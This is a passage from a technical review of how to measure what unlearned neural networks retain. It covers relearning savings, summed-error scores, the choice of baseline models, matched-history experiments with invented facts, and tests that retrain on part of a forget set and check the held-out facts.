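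The average gain subtracts each model's own starting accuracy, but this only partly corrects for different starting points. Over the tests at steps 8, 16 and 24, the average gain is 15.7 points for the reference, 42.3 for model A and 26.0 for model B. Model B gains more than the reference only because it starts on a steeper part of the same curve. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses a gain of this kind, based on the log-odds of the right answer, and further adjusts for the remaining difference in starting level.

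An early gain can also miss savings that appear late. Hetherington and Seidenberg would have found none if they had stopped after five epochs.

### Adding up the error

A third kind of score uses the whole curve. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up how wrong the model still is at every moment of relearning. With Φ(t) for its error on the forget set after *t* steps, and Φ* for the error of a model fully trained on that set, their *relearning convergence delay* is

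RCD = ∫₀^∞ (Φ(t) − Φ*) dt

On a graph, this is the area between the falling error curve and the level where it ends up. Nobody can train forever, so in practice they take a sum over a limited number of rounds, *K*:

RCD ≈ Σ (Φ(t) − Φ*), for t = 0 to K

For image classifiers, they retrained each model for 100 epochs and added up its error rate after each epoch. In one comparison, a model retrained without the forget set scored 44.91, about the same as getting everything wrong for 45 epochs and everything right after that. A model unlearned by training on random labels scored 30.82. SCRUB, a method that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, scored 8.37, and plain fine-tuning on the retain set scored 4.32. Using the first model's score as the denominator in the formula for S gives savings of 31%, 81% and 90% for the other three.

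The sum avoids both an arbitrary threshold and reliance on a single moment. Its weakness is that it mixes a model's starting error with its speed of learning, as Tran and Woo's own mathematics shows. They consider an idealised case in which the loss is shaped like a bowl and training always moves straight downhill. In that case,

RCD ≤ (λ₁ / λ_d) × (L₀ − L*)

*L₀* is the loss at the start of relearning, and *L** is the lowest possible loss. λ₁ and λ_d measure how sharply the bowl curves in its steepest and flattest directions. When λ₁ is much larger than λ_d, training is slow, because steps small enough to be stable in the steepest direction make little progress along the flattest one.

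The proof first shows that, with a suitable step size, each step removes at least a share λ_d/λ₁ of the gap between the current loss and the lowest one. If that share never falls during training, which Tran and Woo assume, the gap after *t* steps is at most (L₀ − L*) × e^(−(λ_d/λ₁)t). Summing this bound over all *t* gives the formula.

So a starting gap of 2 with a ratio of 10 has the same limit as a gap of 0.5 with a ratio of 40, though the second model starts out better and learns more slowly. Large networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, and the limit only bounds the score, but the score in the invented example also mixes starting accuracy with learning speed. The errors in the table add up to 3.32 for the reference, 2.12 for model A and 1.93 for model B. By this total, model B seems to have retained the most, even though it learns no faster than the reference from the same starting accuracy.

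Damage to a network can also slow relearning. In one of Tran and Woo's experiments, a method called SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set, produced a model that was fairly slow to relearn. But that model was only 56.9% accurate on the data it was supposed to keep, compared with 93.0% for a retrained model. Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better and designed their own unlearning method to increase it. The right target for testing whether the knowledge is gone is the retrained model's delay, and a much longer delay suggests that the network has changed in some other way.

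### Facts that never come back

Some facts may still be below the threshold when the retraining budget runs out, and leaving them out of the average can reverse the result.

Suppose the forget set has ten facts and the budget is 100 steps. The reference model learns six facts in 40 steps each and fails to learn the other four. The unlearned model relearns the same six in 24 steps each and the other four in 80 steps each, so it is faster on every fact. But averaged over the facts that each model learned, the reference takes 40 steps and the unlearned model takes 46.4, so savings are −16%. The unlearned model's average is higher because it includes the four hard facts, which the reference's average leaves out.

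One remedy is to count each fact a model fails to learn within 100 steps as taking 100 steps. The reference's average becomes 64 steps, and savings become 27.5%. This understates the savings, because the reference would have needed more than 100 steps to learn its four missing facts. If the unlearned model had also failed to learn some facts, the estimate could be too high or too low. The median is safer as long as both models learn more than half the facts. Here the median is 40 steps for the reference and 24 for the unlearned model, which gives savings of 40%. If either model learns fewer, the experimenter can report the share of facts each model has learned at every test. Medical researchers do much the same when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

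Summed error doesn't need any of this, because a fact that never comes back adds error at every test. The total still depends on the budget, because if the reference is still making many mistakes at the last test, a longer run would widen the gap between it and a model that has already finished relearning.

### The optimiser changes the answer

Tran and Woo repeated their classifier tests at three learning rates, each a tenth of the one before. The ranking of the unlearning methods stayed mostly the same. But in the tests on removing whole classes of images, the scores at the lowest rate were almost indistinguishable, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

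The choice of optimiser may matter more. Tran and Woo's own method adds noise to the weights, which lengthened relearning in classifiers retrained by gradient descent. They also added noise to an image generator that had unlearned nudity, then retrained it with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The noise shortened relearning slightly, from 538.0 to 524.1 with one unlearning method and from 530.4 to 525.4 with another. They attribute the reversal to Adam, but it could also come from the switch from classifiers to an image generator. The differences are also small, at 1% to 3%.

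Ashley and colleagues compared optimisers more systematically, in small networks that forgot through ordinary training. A network learned to tell handwritten 1s from 2s, then 3s from 4s, and then went back to the 1s and 2s with new examples. They ran this 500 times with each of four optimisers, and repeated the experiment with pictures of clothes instead of digits. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in proportion to the gradient for the current example. Momentum adds a running average of earlier changes, RMSProp adjusts the step size for each weight, and Adam does both.

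The table gives the average number of steps to learn the first pair, the average number to relearn it, and the savings calculated from those averages.

| Optimiser | Digits: first learning | Digits: relearning | Savings | Clothes: first learning | Clothes: relearning | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 105.7 | 52.1 | 51% | 58.2 | 75.9 | −30% |
| RMSProp | 60.2 | 49.3 | 18% | 36.4 | 80.9 | −122% |
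| Momentum | 135.9 | 155.0 | −14% | 107.5 | 205.3 | −91% |
| Adam | 83.0 | 136.1 | −64% | 59.9 | 153.2 | −156% |

Ashley and colleagues also measured *retention*, the accuracy on the first pair just after the network had mastered the second. On digits, RMSProp had by far the best retention, but SGD had the best savings. On clothes, retention was below 0.1% with every optimiser, too low to distinguish them, but relearning times differed widely. Ashley and colleagues recommend always reporting both measures. Each experiment used the same optimiser throughout, so the results don't separate its effect on forgetting from its effect on relearning.

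The savings are probably negative because, by the time the network returns to the 1s and 2s, it has learned to classify every digit as a 3 or a 4. It has to unlearn this bias first, whereas an untrained network doesn't have it. A network trained only on 3s and 4s would have the same bias, so savings measured against that network might well be positive. Ashley and colleagues did not run this comparison, but their figures show why measuring savings against a network's own first learning can hide what it has retained.

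### What repetition does

Testing how fast a network relearns requires training it, so each test changes the network. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) taught networks to answer ten yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. They added one question at a time, each time training the network until it was at least 95% accurate on every question so far.

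Adding a question usually lowered accuracy on the older ones to below 95%, but restoring it took fewer examples with each round of training. The number of examples fell roughly as a power law, in which every doubling of the number of rounds cuts the examples needed by the same proportion. For example, if the second round takes half as many examples as the first, the fourth takes half as many as the second. Davidson and Mozer also measured accuracy after a fixed 22,500 examples, and it was highest for the questions that needed the least retraining.

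Some of this was general improvement, since the networks also learned new questions faster and faster from the third question onwards. Ebbinghaus's fraction would count this speedup as memory of the old questions, just as it does when people get better at learning nonsense syllables. Comparing against a reference model that has had the same general practice removes most of the problem.

Davidson and Mozer also copied their networks at various stages and trained the copies on the newest question alone. The more often a network had practised an old question, the more slowly it forgot that question. If unlearned language models behave similarly, they may relearn a fact that appeared thousands of times in the original training faster than one that appeared twice, and an average over the whole forget set would hide the difference. An experimenter trying a second learning rate should also restart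 from the unlearned weights as they were before the first relearning test, because that test will itself produce savings.

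## Choosing the model to compare with

A relearning time means little without a baseline, as Deeb and Roger objected, and the verdict can depend on which model supplies it.

### Models that recover what they never knew

Developers sometimes want an image classifier to forget a whole class, such as one person's face. A classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called *features*, and its final layer scores those features against each class's weights. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) introduced a quick relearning test that changes only this final layer. The tester averages the features of a few pictures from the forgotten class and uses the average to restore that class's weights. Many unlearned classifiers then recognise the class again, which the paper attributes to structure that unlearning left behind in the features.

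In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) gave the same test to ten unlearning methods and to networks retrained without the class. Each test used five pictures of the forgotten class, and they ran it on three collections of small photographs with 10, 100 and 200 categories. The table gives the average accuracy on the forgotten class after the test for the retrained networks and four of the methods. Before the test, the retrained networks scored 0% and none of the others averaged more than 8.4%. The Bad Teacher method trains a network to imitate an untrained one on the forgotten class.

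| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 10.5% | 39.6% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 4.8% | 26.3% | 47.6% |
| SCRUB | 1.4% | 47.2% | 59.2% |
| SalUn | 44.4% | 41.1% | 57.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 70.9% | 88.3% | 86.2% |

On CIFAR-100, the retrained networks reached 39.6% on classes they had never seen, and 69% on the easiest one. A network that can tell 99 other kinds of object apart already has features for things like fur and wheels, and it can combine these into a rough new class after seeing five pictures. Networks fine-tuned on the retain set recovered to 26.3%, which is less than the retrained networks reached, so that figure alone doesn't show that they kept hidden knowledge. The same test separates the two groups well on TinyImageNet, where the retrained networks averaged 4.2% and every unlearning method averaged at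 least 37%. A baseline measured on one dataset therefore can't be used for another.

The five pictures may themselves have taught the retrained networks the class, but Dehghani and colleagues' own test uses no pictures. They generate random feature lists, label the ones the classifier is least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrain the final layer. Networks retrained this way recovered even more, averaging 32.7%, 46.7% and 39.4% on the three datasets. This is probably because a classifier also tends to be unsure about pictures of unfamiliar objects, so giving the forgotten class's name to whatever it is unsure about will catch many of them.

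Dehghani and colleagues handle this by subtracting the retrained network's result. They first compute a relearning score from two numbers. *R_f* is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and *R_r* is 1 minus any drop in accuracy on the other classes:

RS = 2·R_f·R_r / (R_f + R_r)

The score is high only if both numbers are high, so a network can't score high by labelling everything as the forgotten class. A rise of 54 points with a drop of 3 gives 2 × 0.54 × 0.97 / 1.51 = 0.69. That is also the highest score any retrained network reached on CIFAR-10 in the test without pictures, so a high score by itself is little evidence of retained knowledge. The evidence is the amount by which the score exceeds the retrained network's score for the same class.

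They report the largest excess among ten forgotten classes as a worst-case warning. The largest of ten differences will usually be positive even when the average difference is zero. For fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the largest excess in the test without pictures was 0.25, although the fine-tuned networks recovered less on average than the retrained ones (33.5% versus 46.7%). An average over classes would be better evidence about a method as a whole.

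Language models can also gain points during relearning without recovering any knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology section of WMDP, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A model that learned to do this would score 21 points above guessing without learning any biology. A model that never saw the material could learn to do the same from the same training, so comparing the two would cancel most of the gain.

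### Matching the histories of a single fact

Even with a retain-only model for comparison, an unlearned model's advantage in relearning may come from familiarity with the names, the possible answers or the type of question rather than memory of the fact. Zhou separated these possibilities using invented facts and three matched training histories.

The 576 facts have the form "Myrorak's element is zoridium". They cover six relations (such as *element*), with eight possible answers per relation and twelve invented names per answer. Zhou first discarded candidate facts for which the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already ranked the intended answer first. Zhou then used 384 facts to choose thresholds and settings, and kept 192 for the final measurements.

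| History | Examples of what the model read |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha; Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium; Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The control model was trained on text containing both *Myrorak* and *zoridium*, but never learned that they belong together. Nelson's shuffled pairs follow the same logic. Zhou also rotated the facts, so that a fact with the learned history in one run had the control history in another. Every comparison is therefore between two histories of the same fact, so differences in difficulty between facts don't bias the result.

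All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou made copies of each model and retrained each copy on a single fact, stated in two new sentences. The questions each copy answered used yet another wording.

Zhou scored the answers in log-odds. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the right answer, counting only the eight possible answers, then

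L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A random guess among eight options gives −1.95, a probability of 50% gives 0, and 90% gives 2.20. The values are in *nats*, logarithmic units based on the natural logarithm. Savings are the average gain after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps with the learned history, minus the same average with the control history.

The savings were 0.177 nats. Three runs with different random seeds gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and each run's 95% interval excluded zero. The effect is small. It multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.19, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 54%.

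To express this in training steps, Zhou taught the models 192 entirely new facts, which took a median of about 3.8 steps to reach a probability of 90%. With the learned history, models reached 90% about 0.69 of a step sooner than with the control history, or 18% of the 3.8 steps. The 3.8 steps come from the new facts, but the saving is measured against the control history, which leaves out any benefit from just knowing the names. Measuring the saving against the new facts too would have counted familiarity with the names as memory of the fact.

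The 18% is less certain than the 0.177 nats. Zhou tested at 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, so a saving of less than one step depends on estimating what happened between tests. In one of the three runs, the interval for the number of steps saved included zero.

The wrong-answer history tests whether practice at answering a question about Myrorak's element, regardless of the answer learned, could explain the learned history's advantage. If so, models that had practised the same question with *queltrium* as the answer should also have beaten the control. Their average advantage was −0.002 nats, and no run showed a clear gain. In the same set of runs, the learned history beat the control by 0.170 nats. This doesn't completely rule out a benefit from practice, because interference from the old wrong answer may have cancelled that benefit.

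In addition, models with the learned history were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead of the control when relearning began, a lead more than twice as large as the savings. Subtracting each model's starting score only partly corrects for this. If Zhou had begun relearning before the stream of new facts, the same formula would have given savings of −4.89 nats, because a model that has already learned the answer can hardly improve.

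Zhou adjusted for the head start in two ways. The first fitted a line relating each fact's savings to its head start and used it to estimate the savings at a head start of zero, which were positive in every run. The second compared gains between the two histories at equal starting levels and gave 0.222, 0.264 and 0.248 nats, all higher than the unadjusted figures. Both methods work well only if the two histories have enough facts at similar starting levels.

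Zhou had planned to avoid the problem by waiting until models with the two histories gave equivalent answers. Zhou measured the distance between the models' answer probabilities, which is 0 for identical models, and set the limit at 0.03 in advance. The distance never fell below about 0.042. Zhou then found that models with the same history but different random seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average, so the limit would have rejected even two models that had learned the same things.

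Yoon and colleagues use a tolerance τ, the difference a developer will accept between an unlearned model and a retain-only one. It has the same weakness if the developer picks it without measuring how much retain-only models normally differ from each other. The developer can measure this by training several of them and comparing both their answers and their relearning times. If two of them need 36 and 44 steps to relearn, an unlearned model that needs 37 has shown no savings.

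Zhou did bring the histories closer by overwriting facts with wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This reduced the gap to 0.09 nats, but only because it ruined the models, so that models with either history did no better than guessing. Zhou excluded these runs because savings measured in a broken model would be meaningless.

The forgetting in Zhou's experiment was partial and came from continued training on other facts, not from an unlearning method. An unlearning method deliberately targets the chosen facts and may leave more or less behind, so the 18% does not indicate how much an unlearned model keeps. The experiment also used one small model and three seeds. It is useful to an evaluator for its design, which can detect what remains of a single association after allowing for familiarity with everything around it.

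### A language lost and relearned

Plantinga and colleagues used a similar control for a whole language. Their speech-recognition models simulate children adopted abroad, who lose their first language but sometimes relearn its sounds unusually quickly. In the main experiment, models trained on German for 8,400 steps and then switched completely to French. Within 4,000 more steps, their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%. It was 25.4% with scrambled audio, so the unscrambled audio barely helped.

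This looks like much more complete forgetting than in Zhou's experiment, but that depends on how the researchers measured it. They connected the part of the model that processes sound, which was still changing, to the part that had produced German text before the switch. As the first part changed, the two may have stopped working together, so this test could have stopped detecting the model's German before the model lost it.

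They then retrained the models on German until accuracy reached 70%. They also trained two other kinds of model on German to the same accuracy, one that had trained only on French and one that had started with English before switching to French. The models that had started with German needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models (95% interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and 12.8% fewer than those that had started with English (10.9% to 14.8%).

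The second comparison matters because English and German are related, and learning any two languages might make a third easier. For every 100 steps the French-only models needed, the German-first models needed 85.7 and the English-first models 98.3. Most of the German-first models' advantage therefore came from their earlier exposure to German.

Plantinga and colleagues also tried to locate the advantage within the network. The part that processes sound has twelve layers. The middle four are the best at telling speech sounds apart, and the first four handle simpler acoustic patterns. The researchers swapped a group of layers between a German-first model and a French-only one. Transplanted layers don't fit their new network at first, so the researchers trained small connecting parts at either end of the group for 2,000 steps on French and froze everything else. Then both models learned German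 as before. This procedure could slow both models, so the researchers looked only at the difference between them.

Exchanging the first four layers narrowed the gap most. Plantinga and colleagues write in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but elsewhere they claim only that a significant fraction of it did, which is the safer reading. Much of what the models had kept seems to have been a way of processing German sounds rather than knowledge of German words. Savings on a whole subject may likewise come from general abilities that survived after the specific content was lost. An evaluator who needs to know whether particular facts survived has to test those facts, with controls like Zhou's.

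### Never-exposed models in tests of unlearning

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) compared small unlearned image generators with a retain-only model. One network generates handwritten digits and had to forget the digit 1, and another generates faces and had to forget male ones. Each unlearned network and a retain-only network then trained for 50 steps on 20 images of the forgotten kind. Mandal and Gottwald counted how many of 128 newly generated images were of that kind, and divided each unlearned network's gain in this count by the retain-only network's gain. A score of 1 means the two gained equally.

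With faces, all four unlearning methods scored above 1, from 1.33 to 1.53, so the networks had probably kept some of what they were meant to forget. With digits, all six methods scored between 0 and 0.32. UNO, the paper's own method, scored 1.36 on faces and 0.27 on digits, so testing it on only one of the two would have given an evaluator the wrong general impression.

Mandal and Gottwald interpret the low scores on digits as successful unlearning, which is too generous because the target is a score of 1. Raising the loss on the forget set scored 0 because it damaged the network so badly that its images were unrecognisable. UNO still drew good digits, so damage that severe can't explain its low score. Unlearning may instead have biased the network against drawing the digit 1, and the network does not behave as if it had never seen that digit.

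Each score also comes from a single training run. The published ratios are consistent with a gain of 70 images for the retain-only face network and gains of 93 to 107 for the unlearned ones. Those differences are too large to be explained by chance in which 128 images the networks drew, but another training run might have given different numbers.

In all of these experiments, the models' answers differed before relearning began, and Zhou had to correct for the difference. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having their bilingual model copy the English-only model's outputs before it relearned Korean. The bilingual model then learned Korean faster than the English-only model at every learning rate they tried, so the result didn't depend on choosing a particular rate.

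In the language experiment, the bilingual model had originally trained on twice as much text as the English-only one, so some of its speed might have come from extra training in general. Lee and colleagues controlled for this in the arithmetic experiment by replacing the missing multiplication and division problems with more English text. Both models therefore trained for 1,000 steps, and the result was the same.

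The reference must therefore be a model that was never trained on the forgotten material, not one that only behaves as if it wasn't. If an evaluator used the bilingual copy as the reference, another model that had retained Korean without showing it would relearn it at a similar speed, and the test would show no savings.

### When a retain-only model is too expensive

Mandal and Gottwald also made a larger image generator, with 675 million weights, forget a breed of dog. They did not train a retain-only version because it would have cost too much. They mention that one unlearning method seemed particularly resistant to relearning in this model, but without a retain-only version to compare with, nobody can tell whether the method removed more or just made the network slower to train. A retain-only version of a large language model would cost far more, so an evaluator will usually need a substitute.

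The substitute that takes the least work is to teach the unlearned model a set of new facts. Hetherington and Seidenberg did this when they compared old sums with new ones in the same network. The evaluator writes facts of the same kind as those in the forget set and measures whether the model learns the forgotten ones faster. If unlearning has damaged the model's general ability to learn, it should learn both sets more slowly. However, the two sets may not be equally hard. Unlike an invented fact, a real fact about a virus fits with other facts the model has learned about viruses. The real fact may therefore be easier to learn even if no trace of it remains, in which case the test would overstate the savings.

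If the forget set is made of invented facts, as in TOFU, training a proper retain-only model takes little compute. *FAME* (2025) uses invented actors in several languages and includes a reference model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. Zhou's matched histories are practical for the same reason, and the whole study took about 300 hours on a single graphics processor. The drawback is that the model learns these facts in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas it learns most real knowledge during its main training. Deeb and Roger tested both kinds, and their results suggest that tests on fine-tuned facts overestimate how well unlearning holds up, so a method that passes on invented facts may still fail on knowledge from the main training.

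A developer can avoid this by planting invented facts in the main training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides pairs of language models made for such experiments. One model in each pair trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text with added book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly chose whether to insert each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The added text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, which has 100 billion tokens.

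These models offer two baselines. The evaluator can make the second model in a pair forget some of the biographies and compare it with the first model, which never saw them. The evaluator can also compare the forgotten biographies with those left out of the second model's training data. The omitted biographies were chosen at random, so they should be as hard to learn as the others on average, and they go through the same unlearning procedure. Because the number of copies of each biography is known, the evaluator can also check whether frequently repeated facts are harder to remove.

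Planted facts are less similar to the knowledge that a developer wants to remove. Wei and colleagues found that a model's memory of an item depended on how often and when it appeared, and on how much other text there was. Items planted only in the first quarter of training left no memory that their tests could detect at the end. Nobody knows these details for the scattered text that taught a model about dangerous viruses, so a developer can't choose planted facts to match it. If an unlearning method removes invented biographies completely, that is evidence about the method, but it doesn't show that the method also removed the virology. The developer must also decide before training begins to plant the facts.

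Another option is to train two smaller models, one with the forget set and one without, and assume that a large model would behave similarly, but that assumption is doubtful. Wei and colleagues' models with 8 billion weights memorised text after fewer repetitions than their models with 1 billion. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares models trained on all the data with models trained after removing text on an unwanted subject, and reports that the gap between them grows with model size. When the experimenters removed individual tokens, their largest filtered model was only as good at the subject as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. These results concern what models have learned by the end of their main training, not how fast they relearn, but they suggest that a large model learns more from the same text and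 therefore has more to retain. Small models could therefore show no savings where a large model would show some.

Another possible substitute comes from a method Lee and colleagues developed to make unlearning last. They trained networks with random starting weights to copy the outputs of models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Some of these copies relearned the forgotten material about as slowly as a model trained without it. An evaluator could use such a copy as the reference without finding and labeling every relevant text in the original training data.

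Training the copy takes a lot of computing power, because it has to learn everything else the model can do. Starting from a partly scrambled version of the unlearned model, instead of random weights, still took 60% to 80% of the computing power of full retraining to reach the same resistance to relearning. The copy also inherits any flaws in the outputs it learns from. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with RMU solved only 62% of the problems it was supposed to retain and still solved 6.8% of those it was supposed to forget, and its copy resisted relearning less than the other copies did. If a copy picks up some of the forgotten ability, it will relearn too fast, and the evaluator will underestimate the savings.

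For dangerous knowledge, the closest substitute for a model that never learned it is a model trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues released several language models with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on unfiltered text and others on text without the biology that WMDP tests. An evaluator can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare its relearning with that of a filtered one. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards withstood. This suggests how slowly a model may learn a large technical subject that is new to it.

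No filter is exact, however. O'Brien and colleagues erred toward removing too much. They dropped every document with two or more terms from a list of suspicious words, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training. In a later phase of training, they tried a second filter that classified the flagged documents by meaning, and nearly half of them passed. A model trained on data filtered by the word list alone therefore lacks a good deal of harmless biology too. It may learn the dangerous material more slowly than a true retain-only model would, which would make an unlearned model's savings look larger than they are. If a filter misses some dangerous documents, the savings can look smaller than they are.

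Of the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, the one trained with the more precise filter in the later phase is probably the better reference. The data for its main training still went through the strict filter. An evaluator could reduce the remaining difference by training the model on ordinary biology before the test, as long as that training includes none of the forgotten material.

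## Relearning part of the forgotten material and testing the rest

The tests so far retrain a model on the same facts it was supposed to forget. This training supplies the answers again, so measuring how much of the recovery is new learning requires a comparison model. An experimenter can avoid this *re-teaching* by splitting the forget set, training the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it only on the others, the *held-out forgotten items*.

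Deeb and Roger use facts such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and the year Pac-Man came out (1980). Nobody could work out either date from the other. Suppose an unlearned model scores no better than chance on a hundred such dates, trains on fifty of them, and then gets most of the other fifty right. The training text did not contain those other dates, so they must already have been in the model's weights. The experimenter can compare the model's score with guessing, and no longer needs to know how fast a model ought to learn.

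The design depends on some facts bringing back others, and it isn't obvious why they should.

### Free-lunch learning

People sometimes show this effect. In 2001, the psychologist James Stone and two colleagues taught people the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, the participants relearned some of the positions, and their memory for the rest improved as well. Stone and the statistician Peter Jupp call this *free-lunch learning*. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), they acknowledge that some studies do not find the effect, and that showing people part of a learned list can make them recall less of the rest.

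*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) proves, for a very simple neural network, that the effect follows from storing each association across many weights. The network has *n* weights and one output, w·x, which is the sum of the inputs after each is multiplied by its weight.

The network learns two sets of associations, A1 and A2, perfectly, with weights w₀. Forgetting then changes the weights to w₀ + *v*. For an item in A1 with input *x*, the output is now wrong by *v*·*x*, so the squared error is (*v*·*x*)².

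Next, the network relearns only A2. Training moves the weights by the shortest route to a point where every answer in A2 is right again. If A2 has n₂ items, their inputs span n₂ directions in the space of weights, and changes in any other direction have no effect on A2's answers. Relearning therefore removes the part of *v* that lies along those n₂ directions and leaves the rest. With *Pv* for the part it removes, the new weights are

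w₂ = w₀ + v − Pv

and the squared error on the A1 item is ((v − Pv)·x)². What happens to this error depends on *v*.

**Random noise.** Suppose *v* is equally likely to point in any direction. The squared error before relearning then averages |v|²|x|²/n. Afterwards it averages |v|²|x − Px|²/n, where *Px* is the part of *x* that lies along the directions of A2. By Pythagoras' theorem, |x − Px|² = |x|² − |Px|², so the average fall is

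|v|²|Px|² / n

which is never negative. As a share of the original error, the fall is |Px|²/|x|². If the inputs also point in random directions, this share averages n₂/n, because A2 covers n₂ of the n possible directions. With 100 weights and 50 relearned items, half of the error on the other items disappears, though the network has not seen them again. The error can still rise in an unlucky case. Jupp and Stone (2008), in *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks*, prove that the probability of this is at most 4/n₂, or 8% with 50 relearned items.

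**Shrinking weights.** Now suppose that forgetting multiplies every weight by the same number *r*, such as 0.5. An A1 item whose right answer is *d* now gets the output *rd*, so its squared error is (1 − r)²d². Let *g* be the output that the same item would get from a network that started with all its weights at zero and learned only A2. After relearning, the output is rd + (1 − r)g, and the squared error is

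(1 − r)²(d − g)² = (1 − r)²(d² − 2dg + g²)

*g* depends on A2 and on the item's input, but not on the item's right answer. If *d* is as likely to be negative as positive, the middle term averages zero, and the error rises on average by (1 − r)²g². The error rises because relearning A2 has added something to the output that is unrelated to the right answer.

For example, a network with two weights might learn A2, the input (1, 0) with the answer 1, and A1, the input (0.6, 0.8) with the answer 1 or −1. Halving the weights then gives A1 a squared error of 0.25 in either case. Relearning A2 lowers that error to 0.04 if A1's answer is 1 but increases it to 0.64 if the answer is −1, raising the average to 0.34. If the weights had been damaged by random noise instead, relearning A2 would have removed 36% of A1's error on average.

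Stone and Jupp also simulated the shrinking case with 100 weights and 50 items in each set. Their formula predicts that the error per item will rise by (1 − r)² on average, which is also the average error before relearning. Relearning half of the items should therefore roughly double the error on the other half.

Whether the rest returns therefore depends on how the network forgot. If it doesn't return, that doesn't prove the network has lost it. For example, a network whose weights have all been halved has lost nothing, since doubling them would restore every answer, yet relearning part of the material makes the rest worse.

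Unlearning a real model fits neither case exactly. The method computes its updates from the forget set, so they are not random. They also do not simply shrink the weights, though many training runs include weight decay, which shrinks them slightly. In addition, a language model is not linear, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning need not take the shortest route back.

The directions that an update takes can matter much more than the number of weights. Suppose the input for each forgotten fact has two parts of equal length, one shared by the whole subject and one specific to that fact, with all the parts at right angles to each other. An unlearning method subtracts a multiple of the shared part from the weights, which makes every answer wrong by the same amount. By the same projection argument, relearning *m* facts reduces the error on every other fact to 1/(m + 1) of its original size.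 Relearning nine facts therefore removes 90% of the error on the others, however many weights there are. If the method instead made each answer wrong by an unrelated amount, relearning some facts would on average not reduce the error on the rest.

### Retraining on four fifths of the facts

Deeb and Roger tested whether this kind of recovery happens in a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They used four collections of facts:

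- *Years* pairs major events of the twentieth century with their dates.
- *MMLU* is the general knowledge test, regrouped into ten categories with little in common. Five categories were for forgetting and five for keeping.
- *WMDP-Deduped* is what remained of WMDP's biology and computer security questions after a strict filter took out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random years of birth.

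The model had picked up the first three from its main training. Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning.

They divided each forget set into five parts of 157 questions. After unlearning all five, they retrained the model on four parts, or 628 questions, and tested it on the fifth. The three unlearning methods were GradDiff, RMU, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they made each method as strong as they could without lowering accuracy on the retain set by more than 5%. They presented the facts as plain sentences during unlearning but as multiple-choice questions during retraining and testing, so a method could not pass by suppressing one wording.

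They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts / original model's accuracy on them

The recovery rate for facts from the main training was at least 88% with all three methods. The methods fell far short of the mutual-information standard, which requires the weights to carry no information about the answer.

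The recovery rate includes credit for guessing, which alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model recovered to 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered only 81% of the original's advantage over guessing. Deeb and Roger also tried six learning rates and kept the best result, which slightly favours a higher recovery rate. Neither point could account for a figure this high, because sampling error is at most about 5.5 points in each accuracy.

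To test whether the methods could remove more if they did not have to protect the retain set, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years questions until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back most of the dates, so the model had kept most of them even while losing much of the knowledge it was supposed to retain.

For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rate for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers was below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so these two methods left little that the test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes to a network that are easy to reverse. However, they tried only one set of fine-tuned facts. An earlier version of that set, in which a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, had led to the opposite conclusion.

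To check whether the test gives false positives, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, six points above guessing, which is about what one would expect from picking the best of many noisy results.

To see whether the test could miss hidden facts, the researchers built a model that was certain to contain some. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays until it was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. The retain set was other people's birthdays, which pushed the model to suppress the birthdays of specific people rather than birthdays in general. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

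This was a hard case for the test, because hiding each fact separately should make it less likely that relearning one brings back another. But the result comes from one artificial model, and many attempts at hiding the facts had failed before this one worked. The test also succeeded against RepNoise, a method designed to make a model hard to fine-tune, after Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths.

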